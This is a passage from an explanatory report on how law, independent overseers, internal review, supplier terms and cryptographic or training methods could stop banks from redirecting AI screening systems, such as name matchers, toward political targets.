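Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose extending the principle from data to models. A developer could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trained a model on someone else's data set, even an anonymous one, would have to find out why it was collected and keep to that purpose. The insurer could then not buy the hospital's model or build its own from the hospital's recordings.

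Developers would also have to assess in advance what harmful uses other people might find for a model. If these included high-risk uses, the developer would have to register the model with an authority, which would list it in a public database. The developer would also need the authority's permission to publish the model for anyone to download. The authority could instead insist on "hosted access", where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and answers requests from approved users. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since a developer can refuse requests to a model it hosts but can't take back one it has published.

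General-purpose language models are hard to fit into the scheme. Their training text comes from many people writing for many different reasons, so the scheme would forbid nearly every use if read strictly and permit nearly any use if read loosely. Hosted access would not suit every bank either. Huyut tested models that a bank can run on its own computers without an outside developer seeing the requests.

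A developer could also word a purpose too broadly, for example by registering a model for "managing customer risk", which covers launderers, late payers and campaigners. Many researchers also hold that purpose limitation hinders data mining, which aims to find things that nobody was looking for. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would leave such research free and restrict only what people do with the resulting model, so volunteers would have more reason to trust researchers with their data. This is a fair answer for hospitals but less persuasive for banks, whose customers do not volunteer their payment data.

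The proposal would not affect the pipeline list if the bank used ordinary fuzzy matching, which involves no trained model. If the bank used a language model to compare names, a registered purpose of "sanctions screening" would give a regulator a definite limit to enforce.

### The AI Act and a system's "intended purpose"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bases most of its duties on a system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Systems for certain listed uses count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the provider writes the description and could claim a harmless purpose to avoid the high-risk category.

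An operator who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change of purpose alone does not trigger these duties. If a bank buys a fraud detector and starts refusing loans based on its scores, it has turned the detector into a credit-scoring system, which is a high-risk use, and it takes on the provider's duties. If the bank instead uses the detector to target pipeline campaigners and closes their current accounts, it takes on no new duties of this kind, because neither activity is on the high-risk list.

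The Act's high-risk list includes systems that judge people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, "with the exception of" those used to detect financial fraud. The preamble gives little reason for the exemption beyond referring to fraud systems that EU law provides for. The likely reason is that banks have to watch for fraud anyway, and lawmakers did not want duties designed for loan decisions to interfere with blocking a stolen card. But a false fraud alert can shut a person out of her account, which may hurt her more than a refused loan. Software that screens for money laundering is not on the list either, unless it also judges creditworthiness.

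The Act may not apply to the name matcher. Roussos and Hajduk quote the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate its outputs. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and a matcher that counts the letters that differ between two names follows such a rule.

The Act's outright ban on "social scoring" comes closer. It covers rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A bank might well break the ban if its model lowered customers' scores for going to demonstrations and it closed accounts on the result. A bank that only matched names against a list probably would not, because matching names does not build up a score over time.

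The EU has also postponed much of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, delayed the duties on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The bans and the duties on general-purpose models still apply, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from |
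|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

The listed uses include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, and the rule that makes an operator responsible for changing a system's purpose is in the postponed part. The bank that turned its fraud detector into a credit scorer would therefore not yet be responsible for it as a provider.

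A private firm's system that is already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats a change of intended purpose as a significant change, so some redirected systems would have to comply. Uploading a list to a matching system would hardly qualify, because operators are already meant to supply lists under its instructions. Public bodies have a fixed deadline instead. Scoring benefit claims is a high-risk use, but an agency that put a model like the Dutch one into service next spring could have until August 2030 to comply.

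### The new anti-money-laundering regulation

The EU's 2024 regulation on money laundering applies from 10 July 2027 and binds banks directly, along with other businesses that have to check their customers. A bank may process the personal data it holds under the regulation only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and may not use the data commercially. The current directive already requires national laws to impose a similar limit.

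Roussos and Hajduk list the information the regulation requires to identify a person: name, date and place of birth, nationality, residence and tax number. The list does not include political views or religion. A bank may process such sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and may not base biased or discriminatory decisions on it.

The regulation also sets conditions for automated decisions, including those made with AI. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks. Decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to check her more or less closely, need "meaningful human intervention". The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except about a suspicious activity report. A bank in the EU could therefore not reject business applicants by score alone, which the commercial bank described by the HKMA apparently does.

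This limit appears to rule out the pipeline list, because the campaigners' names do not come from customer checks and opposing a pipeline is not money laundering. But it covers only data that the bank processes under the regulation, and the bank holds the same names and addresses under its contract with the customer. A manager could say that the list served the bank's own policy on reputation, in which case only the GDPR could prevent its use. The manager could also say that the campaigners might be financing terrorism, which would be hard to disprove from outside unless the campaigners sued, as Rote Hilfe did.

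### Which legal basis allows a bank to train AI

The GDPR requires one of six legal grounds for every use of personal data, and scholars disagree about which one lets a bank train screening software on its customers' records. The two serious candidates are that the law obliges the bank to do it and that the bank has a legitimate interest that the customers' own interests do not outweigh.

Roussos and Hajduk reject legal obligation as a basis for training. They accept that banks' legal duty to check customers and monitor payments covers the checks themselves. But no law requires banks to use AI for this, and banks choose it to save staff and time. They therefore doubt that training is "necessary" in the sense that the GDPR demands. The opposing argument is that a bank with a billion transactions a month can't monitor them by hand, so in practice it must use software to meet its duty, and software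 that learns needs data to learn from. A Dutch court gave this view some support in 2022, when it ruled for the online bank Bunq against the Dutch central bank in a dispute over using AI to monitor risk. But older, rule-based software can also meet the duty, though with many more false positives.

Roussos and Hajduk favour legitimate interest, which requires three steps. The bank has to name a lawful interest, show that it needs personal data to pursue it, and weigh the interest against the effects on customers. The first two are fairly easy, because the regulation recognises the fight against money laundering as a matter of public interest and because anonymous data would make a poorer model. The third is difficult, because a customer may expect her bank to monitor her payments but not to train a model on them, and because regular purchases at a liquor shop can suggest an addiction. Roussos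 and Hajduk think that a bank can pass the third step if it adds safeguards, such as masking identities, waiting a while after collecting data before training on them, and letting customers opt out.

The choice of legal basis matters for customers because the GDPR lets them object to processing based on legitimate interest, but not to processing that the law requires. The drawback of an opt-out is that launderers have the best reason to use it. If they did, they would still be monitored, but the model would have fewer examples of their behaviour to learn from.

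Neither ground would permit the pipeline list. No law obliges the bank to find campaigners, and its interest in avoiding them would probably not outweigh their own interests. The dispute does affect a bank that retrains its model on the results of such a list, because if it relies on legitimate interest, it has to write down what the training is for and justify it.

### American privacy law follows the data, not the purpose

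The US has no general federal rule of purpose limitation. In 1976 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Under the Act, a federal agency generally needs a customer's permission, a warrant, a subpoena or a formal written request to get her records, and usually has to notify her so that she can object.

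The Act's exceptions are broad. A bank may, on its own initiative, tell an agency that it has information about a possible crime and name the customer. Suspicious activity reports are exempt because another law requires them. Bank supervisors can read files during examinations, and investigators of terrorism and espionage have special procedures. The Act also binds only the federal government and the banks that deal with it, not the states.

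A second law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, requires a bank to describe how it shares customers' private information and let them opt out before it gives that information to an unrelated firm. These requirements don't apply when the bank shares the information for purposes such as preventing fraud or obeying the law.

Neither Act limits what a bank searches for in its own records, so the pipeline list would be lawful under both as long as the results stayed inside the bank. When Bank of America gave the FBI a list of people who had used its cards around Washington, the 1978 Act governed the handover but not the search that produced the list.

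### Executive Order 14331

President Trump's order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, is the closest American measure to a ban on the pipeline list. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as refusing or restricting financial services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of a lawful business that the provider disfavours for political reasons. It calls for banks to base decisions on "individualized, objective" analysis of risk. If the bank closed the campaigners' accounts because of their views, the closures would clearly meet this definition, as WePay's treatment of slogans did.

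But the order binds federal agencies. It prompted the OCC's review, and it directed bank regulators to drop reputation risk from their guidance and to punish past debanking where the law allowed. Since a president can't create new offences by order, regulators must find an existing statute that the bank has broken, and few statutes protect political opinion. Like most executive orders, it gives customers no right to sue. It also concerns access to services, so a bank that flagged and watched the campaigners but left their accounts open would arguably not be debanking them.

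The order would still have made the manager more cautious, since dropping a customer for her politics can now lead to a federal investigation. That deterrent lasts only as long as the government is interested in such cases, and the Treasury's campaign against "antifa" funding suggests that this interest is selective.

### The rule on reputation risk

The 2026 rule that removed reputation risk from supervision binds even fewer bodies, the OCC and the FDIC, which published it in the Federal Register (2026). It took effect on 9 June. It forbids the two agencies to criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk, defined as harm to the public's view of a bank for reasons not clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition. Even an examiner's spoken remark can count as a penalty. The agencies may not press a bank to drop or accept a customer on this ground, or encourage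 it to act against anyone because of political or religious views or protected speech.

The agencies based the change partly on an OCC finding that its examiners' ratings of reputation risk did not help predict bank failures after accounting for the main financial ratings. This is a reasonable argument against a separate rating, but not a conclusive one, because failures are rare and a bank may have fixed a problem after an examiner raised it. The agencies told commenters who cited the 2023 bank failures that depositors had lost confidence in those banks' finances, which examiners may still criticise.

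Two exceptions matter for screening. The bar on acting against people for their views does not protect anyone under US sanctions, so the State Department's listing of Antifa Ost is unaffected. The agencies can also still enforce the Bank Secrecy Act, but they may not use money-laundering concerns as a pretext for acting on reputation risk. They say that thin justification, different treatment of similar customers, or a measure that cuts a whole group off from banking would suggest a pretext. These signs are sensible, but the agencies would be checking their own conduct for them.

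The rule would not have stopped the pipeline list, because it applies only when a regulator is behind the request. Some commenters wanted it to cover banks that debank customers on their own initiative, but the agencies said this was outside the scope of the rulemaking. The rule would also not have applied to FinCEN's material after 6 January 2021, because FinCEN is a different agency. The OCC co-signed the immigration advisory four days before the rule took effect, and could probably have signed it afterwards too, because immigration status is not a political view.

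The Federal Reserve, which supervises many other banks, proposed its own version in February 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). A published rule is at least harder to undo than an executive order, because a new president could revoke the order in a day, while the OCC and the FDIC would normally have to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review.

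## Outside checks on a change of target

The bank that uploads the pipeline list would normally judge for itself whether the upload is legal. Outsiders can stop it only if they learn of it in time and have the power to act. The best-documented attempt to give outsiders that knowledge and power is an agreement on American searches of SWIFT payment messages, in force since 2010.

### Searches of SWIFT messages

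Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and began ordering SWIFT to hand over payment messages. At the time, SWIFT kept identical copies in Europe and the United States, so the Treasury could get all the messages it wanted from the US copy. In January 2010 SWIFT split its storage between the two. The Treasury then needed European consent to get messages stored in Europe, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The European Parliament rejected a first deal and accepted a stricter one, which took effect in August 2010.

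The European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) allows the US Treasury to use the messages only against terrorism and its financing. It bans data mining and automated profiling, and forbids the Treasury to connect the messages to any other database.

1. About once a month, the Treasury asks SWIFT for certain types of message from certain countries, and sends a copy of the request to Europol, the EU's police agency.
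2. Europol checks that the request is justified and as narrow as possible. SWIFT may not send anything until Europol confirms this.
3. SWIFT sends the messages in bulk, and the Treasury stores them for up to five years.
4. An analyst who wants to search them must enter evidence linking the person to terrorism. The system is designed not to run a search without it.
5. Overseers review the search while it runs or afterwards. They can demand more justification or block it.

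SWIFT appointed three full-time overseers and the European Commission appointed another. Between December 2018 and November 2021 the Treasury's analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers checked all of them within one working day, questioned 697 and blocked 114, about one in 260. The Treasury shares no results until the overseers have finished checking. They can therefore find and stop a bad search within a working day, a safeguard that Canadian protesters and Dutch parents could not count on.

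The check is affordable because the overseers review searches, which are far fewer than payments. At 828 searches a month, each of the four overseers has about ten to read per working day. A bank could easily have someone read every change to its lists, though it could not pay outsiders to read every alert.

The overseers blocked the 114 searches because the terms were too broad, which is over-application. The Commission reports no attempt to search for anything other than terrorism. The rule may have deterred such attempts. But the overseers judge a search largely by the reason the analyst gives, so a well-written false reason might get past them.

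The evidence that nothing worse got through is thinner than it looks. European reviewers picked 20 searches at random, examined the logs and found no breach. If 14% of all searches had broken the rules, a sample of 20 would still have come up clean about one time in twenty, because

(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05.

The reviewers would have needed to sample about 300 searches to rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence. They also could not see some details of the searches they sampled, because those details were classified.

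### Europol's check on the requests

Europol's check comes earlier, before the messages leave Europe. The first four American requests were almost identical and too abstract for anyone to verify, according to the European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report* (2011). American officials had persuaded some Europol staff by giving them more information orally, and Europol's data-protection watchdog could not find out what that information was.

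Several members of the Parliament thought that Europol was the wrong body for the job. One, Sarah Ludford, compared the arrangement to putting "the fox in charge of the chicken coop". Europol benefits from the searches because it receives almost half of the leads they produce. In the three years to November 2021 it made or passed on 508 requests for searches, while also checking 33 American requests for data. It never needed to ask for more information about any of them. The Commission attributes this to better American paperwork. Europol's officers also know more about terrorism than most judges would. Even so, it is hard to call Europol independent, because it depends on the data it is supposed to restrict.

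The European Data Protection Supervisor inspected this check in February 2019. EDPS (2019) found that Europol managed it well overall, but that the monthly requests were long, changed little and did not mark what had changed. A reader who had seen nearly the same pages a month before could therefore miss a new country or type of message. Function creep tends to go unnoticed in this way, and the remedy was simply to print the changes in bold. Europol also had to rely on the Treasury's account of the yearly analysis behind the requests, and nobody confirmed that Europol and SWIFT had received the same document.

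Europol can't measure the result either. It neither sees the messages nor knows how many SWIFT sends, according to a statement by its watchdog quoted in Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*. Statewatch's *EU-USA* quotes the watchdog as seeing "a clear tension" between narrow requests and a programme that relies on massive, regular transfers.

### How far the limit to terrorism reaches

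The agreement defines terrorism widely enough to include acts that risk damage to infrastructure, if the aim is to force a government to act or not to act, and paying for such acts. Suppose one of the 500 pipeline campaigners wrecked a pumping station to make the government cancel the project. The Treasury could arguably search for his payments and those of anyone who knowingly financed him. It could not search for the other 499 just because they share his opinion, since every search needs evidence about its own subject. For lawful campaigners, this evidence requirement probably matters more than the definition of terrorism.

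The Treasury has changed its focus within the definition. After its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, it recommended adding three jurisdictions to its requests, to counter racially or ethnically motivated violent extremists, and dropping three that had been less useful. This was a change of target, but the Treasury recorded its reasons and Europol could see the new requests. The published figures stop in November 2021, four years before the State Department listed Antifa Ost, so they can't show how the overseers would treat a search for a group that the US calls terrorist and the EU does not.

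The system seems to have remained useful despite the limit. European authorities received 47,845 leads from their own requests in those three years, and the Commission found that the searches had helped to investigate the attack in Vienna. This record is evidence against the objection that a strict purpose would make an operator's software ineffective.

An agreement covering one route to the data does not control other routes. In 2013, allegations emerged that American agents had entered SWIFT through a back door, and that October the European Parliament voted to suspend the agreement. Finextra's *EU to maintain bank data sharing deal with US government following assurances* reports that the EU kept it after receiving assurances. The Treasury has since told European reviewers that no US agency has collected SWIFT's European messages outside the agreement. The reviewers recorded this statement,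 but their remit did not let them test it across the whole US government.

Anyone designing a similar check can learn from two smaller failures. In 2020 the Treasury found that it had kept raw messages for about six months after deleting them from its searchable database, even though an auditor had been present when staff made the copy. The remedy was a daily automatic notice to the auditor. Analysts also open many messages for a few seconds and use none of them, but these messages count as "extracted", so the five-year limit no longer applies to them. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes them.

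The American side has its own overseer, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In 2020 it praised the programme's design and recommended more written guidance and more privacy staff. By April 2026 the board had one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A government can weaken a check like this by leaving seats empty, without changing the rules.

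### What a customer can find out

The person whose payments are searched knows least about the search. Under the SWIFT agreement, she can ask through her national data-protection authority whether the US Treasury has respected her rights, but she has no right to know whether anyone looked at her payments. By 2022, nobody had made a claim for redress in the US.

A bank customer at least notices when her account closes. Since 28 April 2026, UK banks and payment companies have had to give 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract for an account, up from two months. They must also explain the decision in writing, in enough detail for the customer to understand it. These rules apply only to contracts made from that date. A bank may close an account sooner if it suspects serious crime, and it need not give an explanation that would break the law, for example by tipping off a suspect.

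If the customer is unhappy with the explanation, she can complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman can look in confidence at evidence that the bank may not show her, order compensation and tell the bank to put things right. It can therefore judge a closure better than the customer can, but it looks at one complaint at a time. Fewer than one UK closure in a hundred reaches it, so if the bank closed the accounts of all 500 campaigners, the ombudsman might receive four or five complaints. Different caseworkers could handle them, and none would have an obvious reason to suspect that the bank had worked from a list.

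A customer can also ask for the data the bank holds about her, and the bank normally has a month to answer. In 2023 the politician Nigel Farage used this right to obtain a file in which staff at Coutts, his private bank, had discussed his views. The file helped start the dispute that led the FCA to question 34 firms. His request probably worked because the staff had written frankly. The owner of the conservative retailer would have found nothing about politics in JPMorgan's edited record.

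American federal law requires lenders to explain why they refused credit, but it has no general requirement for banks to explain why they closed a current account. Supporters of such a requirement argue that banks would think harder about their reasons if they had to state them. Banks reply that they can't explain a closure that followed a suspicious activity report.

The difficulty goes further than those closures. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts, 300 of them after a report, and the law makes it explain the other 700. Every customer who receives no explanation can now work out that the bank reported her. To keep the secret, the bank must also stay silent towards some customers it did not report. If it may do so whenever it has a concern about financial crime, and that covers 900 of the closures, the chance that a silent letter hides a report falls to

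300 / 900 ≈ 33%.

A launderer learns much less from that, but only 100 customers get an explanation. A wider exception hides the reports better, but it also makes it easier for a manager who dislikes campaigners to use the exception by writing "financial crime" in the file.

This is a good reason to doubt that compulsory explanations would expose much repurposing, though they would help people whose accounts closed because of a missing document or a mistaken address. Someone allowed to read the reports, such as an ombudsman or a bank examiner, has to check the other closures. If the bank watches a customer but keeps her account open, none of these rights helps her, because she gets no letter.

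### Review inside the bank

A bank's own staff could catch the pipeline list before it produced any matches. Large banks have teams that test whether a model does its job and where it fails. These validators are supposed to be independent of the people who built the model.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC changed the American standard for this work by jointly issuing the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to criticise a model and have enough standing to get it changed. It states that an accurate model can be very risky if misused. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, it should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls.

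This rule has little force, although it sounds right for a change of target. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it were law. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance also leaves out much of the software that screens customers. It excludes rule-based programs with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and generative AI, which it considers too new. Applying those definitions to the six settings an operator can change gives roughly this result.

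| What the operator changes | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| The list in a simple name matcher | Probably not, because the matcher only follows rules |
| The written instructions to a language model | No |
| The labels that train a monitoring model | Yes |
| The data fed into a monitoring model | Yes |
| The threshold | Yes for a learned model, probably not for a simple matcher |
| What happens to a flagged customer | Only if the bank treats it as a new use of a covered model |

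The guidance therefore does not cover the two quickest ways to redirect a system, which are to give it a new list or new instructions. The agencies tell banks to choose their own suitable controls for whatever falls outside the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. It also withdrew the 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance, the only document of this kind written for such systems.

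Even where the guidance applies, it defines model risk as possible financial harm from a model, so a validator would ask what the pipeline list could cost the bank, perhaps in fines or a lawsuit. As with the closure rule, the campaigners' loss counts only if it also costs the bank money.

A bank can set itself a stricter rule by treating every list and set of instructions as part of the model, so that none goes live until someone outside the department that requested it has approved its purpose in writing. A few hours' delay would be tolerable for an internal list, and official sanctions updates could go live immediately because their source is already approved. The FCA's finding that some firms could not show recent senior review of excluded list entries suggests that many banks are some way from doing this.

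Internal reviewers are better placed than anyone else to learn of a change before it takes effect, but they are employees. If a validator refuses to sign, an executive who wants the list can overrule her or ask someone else. She may also share the executive's opinion of the campaigners.

### Suppliers and their terms of use

SWIFT supplies messages to the Treasury and has its own overseers working there, who can block a search. Its auditors also monitor the deletion of old messages. SWIFT could insist on these checks because the Treasury had no other source for the messages and because European law backed it. The companies that sell software and data to banks have neither advantage.

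Watchlist vendors usually license their data for compliance screening, so a bank that used a vendor's list to choose whom to hire or lend to might break the contract. But the manager typed in the pipeline names, so the licence for the vendor's names does not cover them. If the matching software runs on the bank's own computers, the vendor would not see the new list unless somebody included it in a support request. A vendor that hosts the software could see the list if its contract allows it to look.

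The guidance on models notes that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods from the bank, and it advises banks to check that a bought model remains fit for its purpose. The bank therefore often has to check a model without knowing how it works, while the vendor, which does know, often cannot see what the model is for.

Large AI companies publish usage policies, which commonly forbid certain kinds of surveillance and the profiling of people by traits such as politics or religion. A company that hosts its model can search customers' requests for breaches and close offenders' accounts. It would have a fair chance of catching an instruction to find supporters of a protest movement, perhaps on the first day. It would be very unlikely to catch the pipeline list, because the bank can ask a language model to compare names without saying why anyone is listed, as Huyut did. Some business contracts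 also stop the AI company from keeping requests, with good reason, since they contain customers' private data.

Requiring each request to state the reason for every listing would help both the supplier and the bank's analysts. Someone could still give a false reason, as with the Treasury's searches, but they would have to put it in writing.

Even a supplier that discovers a breach can respond only by cutting the bank off. That would also stop the bank's legally required sanctions screening and lose the supplier a large customer. The bank could then move to a model that runs on its own computers, where no supplier could monitor its use.

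## Technical methods for binding a model to its purpose

A supplier that can't watch how a bank uses a model could try to build a limit into the model before handing it over. Researchers have tested such limits mostly on image classifiers and small language models. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and use cryptography to record its settings, so that an operator who changes a list or a threshold leaves evidence. For name-matching software, recording the settings is more promising, though it cannot show whether the names on a list belong there.

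### Training a model to fail at other tasks

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it makes fewer errors. Non-transferable learning reduces errors on approved data and deliberately increases them on other data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

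L = L_S − min(β, α × L_A)

L_S is the model's error on the approved data and L_A its error on the blocked data. Because of the minus sign, training can reduce L by making the model worse on the blocked data. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so that errors on the approved data count ten times as much, and β to 1. Suppose the error is 0.05 on the approved data and 2.3 on the blocked data, which is about the error of a model that guesses among ten answers. Then

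L = 0.05 − 0.1 × 2.3 = −0.18.

β is a cap. Without it, training could keep reducing L by making the answers on blocked data ever more wrong, while neglecting the approved task. The full version also multiplies L_A by a measure of how differently the model represents the two kinds of data internally, so training pushes those representations apart as well.

Wang and colleagues tested non-transferable learning on five collections of digit images. An ordinary model trained on one collection read 97.0% of the digits in another correctly. After non-transferable learning it read 11.7%, hardly better than guessing, while accuracy on the approved collections fell by only 1% to 2.3%. Digits are easy to recognise, though. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) ran the same method on nine sets of images. On the hardest, the training largely destroyed the ability it was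 meant to preserve, and accuracy on the approved data fell from 45.6% to 7.6%.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, considered an operator who retrains a model for a new task. One of their examples is an oppressive government that adapts a language model to identify dissidents. They measured the head start that a ready-made model gives such an operator:

head start = best result from the ready-made model − best result from a blank model

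Both models get the same small set of examples and the same number of retraining attempts. If the head start is zero or less, the operator would do at least as well starting with a blank model.

To remove the head start, Henderson and colleagues simulate the misuse during training. Their method repeatedly retrains a copy of the model for the blocked task, checks how well the copy does, and then changes the original so that the next copy will do worse. It also keeps training the original on the approved task. They tested the method on a small language model that learned to identify people's professions from their biographies, with all the pronouns replaced by "they". The blocked task was to identify the people's gender. When they retrained the protected model to identify gender, it did about as well as a blank model, even after 50 attempts to find the best way of retraining it. It remained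 good at identifying professions.

The developer has to know the blocked task in advance and have data on it. A supplier could block "identify gender", but it couldn't list every group that some future manager might dislike. An operator with plenty of data could also avoid the block by training a model from scratch. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) extends the idea to larger language models, so that training them for harmful tasks also damages their general abilities. People who hold a model's weights can often undo such limits, as Hong and colleagues found for image models and *TamperBench* (2026) found for safeguards in open language models.

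### Why a new list gets past the limit

Even a limit that nobody could undo would not prevent use of the pipeline list, because comparing customers' names with a list is the matcher's approved task. A name matcher's list and settings determine its purpose, so training the weights differently can't protect that purpose.

A developer could try to make the matcher work only on names typical of sanctions lists. If those names were mostly Russian and Arabic, the matcher would miss a sanctioned man called John Smith and still flag a campaigner called Nadia Petrova, because its training would have covered the origin of names but not the reasons people are on the list.

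Restricting the model makes more sense when its purpose is partly built into its weights. A bank would have to retrain a transaction-monitoring model to make it find donors to a protest movement, and building it as a self-destructing model might make the retraining slower and more expensive.

*Catch-Only-One* (2025) instead recodes the data so that one authorised model can use them and other models do little better than guess. A bank could send a contractor recoded payment records that only its money-laundering detection model could use. But the bank would still hold the originals, and the recoding would not prevent anyone from giving the authorised model a new list.

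Wang and colleagues also trained models that worked only on images carrying a special patch. One such model correctly read 98.5% of the marked digits in its approved collection and an average of 13.0% of the digits in other data. A name matcher that accepted only marked list entries would be much closer to what banks need, if the manager couldn't make the mark himself. Wang and colleagues left forged patches for later work. Digital signatures, which already exist in cryptography, are a good answer because only the holder of a secret key can produce one and anyone can check it.

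### Sealing the settings

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) compares a cryptographic commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. To make one, a bank runs a file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and in practice nobody can find another file with the same code. The bank publishes the code and keeps the file. If a court later demands the file, anyone can hash it again and check whether the result matches the published code.

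An outsider could uncover a short secret by hashing every possible value and seeing which code matches. A whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, for example, has only 101. The bank therefore adds a long random number before hashing and keeps it as the opening key. A dishonest bank could still seal a meaningless file or destroy the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing file, much as a court may do when a party destroys evidence.

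The bank also has to publish its codes somewhere it can't edit, such as a public append-only log, where people can add lines but not remove them. Each line includes a hash of the line before, so changing an old line would change every later one, and anyone with a copy would notice. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes that governments keep records of this kind, which nobody could back-date and which could show that secret records comply with secret rules. The log protects against rewriting only if outsiders keep copies, because otherwise the bank could rebuild the whole chain.

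### A list, a threshold and a model under one hash

Suppose that on 1 March the bank's matcher uses a list of 20,000 entries, a threshold of 85 and version 4 of a matching model. The bank hashes each of the three, then hashes the three codes together and puts the result in the log. On 12 April the manager adds one campaigner's name, and the bank's software seals the settings again. (The codes below are invented and shortened. Real ones usually have 64 characters.)

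| What the bank seals | 1 March | 12 April |
|---|---|---|
| List | 20,000 entries, code a41f | 20,001 entries, code 5d90 |
| Threshold | 85, code c7e2 | 85, code c7e2 |
| Model | Version 4, code 08bb | Version 4, code 08bb |
| Code in the public log | e36a | 91f4 |

The public sees only that the code changed from e36a to 91f4 on 12 April. An auditor can ask the bank for the three component codes, check that they combine into 91f4, and find that only the list has changed. She can then demand to see the new entry.

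The auditor can check that an entry is on the list without seeing the other 20,000 names. The bank hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one code is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the list, the bank needs to show only one code from each round of pairing, or about 15, since 2^15 is 32,768. A similar short proof shows that the old entries are all still on the list. If the bank's format requires every entry to include a reason and the name of the person who asked for it, the auditor sees those too.

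Official sanctions lists change so often that a real bank would publish a new code almost every day, and the change on 12 April would not stand out. The bank should therefore seal the official lists separately from its own internal list. Because the official lists are public, anyone could hash them and check that the bank is using the complete current version. The bank would then need to explain only changes to the internal list. European data-protection inspectors wanted something similar when they complained that the US Treasury's monthly requests did not mark what had changed.

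The auditor still can't tell from the codes whether the list is just. If the bank had included the campaigners on 1 March, the log would show no changes to the list, and every check would succeed even though the list was unjust. Kroll and colleagues' methods can establish what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an operator applied the same announced rules in every case. They accept that this doesn't make the rules good policy.

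### Checking that the bank used what it sealed

The log shows which settings the bank sealed, but its computers may have used others. An examiner who may see customers' data can check by running some alerts again. Suppose 500 of the bank's 10,000 alerts came from a hidden list. If the examiner picks 60 alerts at random and puts those customers through the sealed settings, the chance that at least one of them produces no alert is

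1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

This check takes almost no computing for a simple matcher. Comparing 60 names with 20,000 entries would take about 21 seconds at the speed of the fuzzy programs that Allen and Hatfield tested. It depends on the bank giving the examiner all its alerts, including those from the hidden list.

People who aren't allowed to see customer records can still check a model's results with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The bank cryptographically seals the model's settings, a customer's record and the outcome, then publishes a proof that applying those settings to that record gives that outcome. The bank's software rewrites the calculation as a long set of equations, and the proof shows that the bank knows numbers that satisfy them all.

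Kroll and colleagues add that a proof could show that a rule uses certain data only for certain purposes. This would resemble a mathematical form of purpose limitation, and it would require a definition of the purpose precise enough for a computer. "Sanctions screening" would have to mean something like "comparison with entries that a named authority has signed".

### What a proof costs in 2026

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Producing one takes far more computation. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters, proving time fell from 88.3 seconds in an early system to 2.2 seconds in a later one, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

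Proving a run of a language model takes more computation, and the speed depends at least as much on the method and hardware as on the model's size. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens (short pieces of text) took about 104 seconds on an ordinary processor. A system that Xia and colleagues describe needs 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. The fastest system they list, from the company Attestable, proves 53 tokens per second on one graphics chip for Gemma 4 31B, a model more than twice as large.

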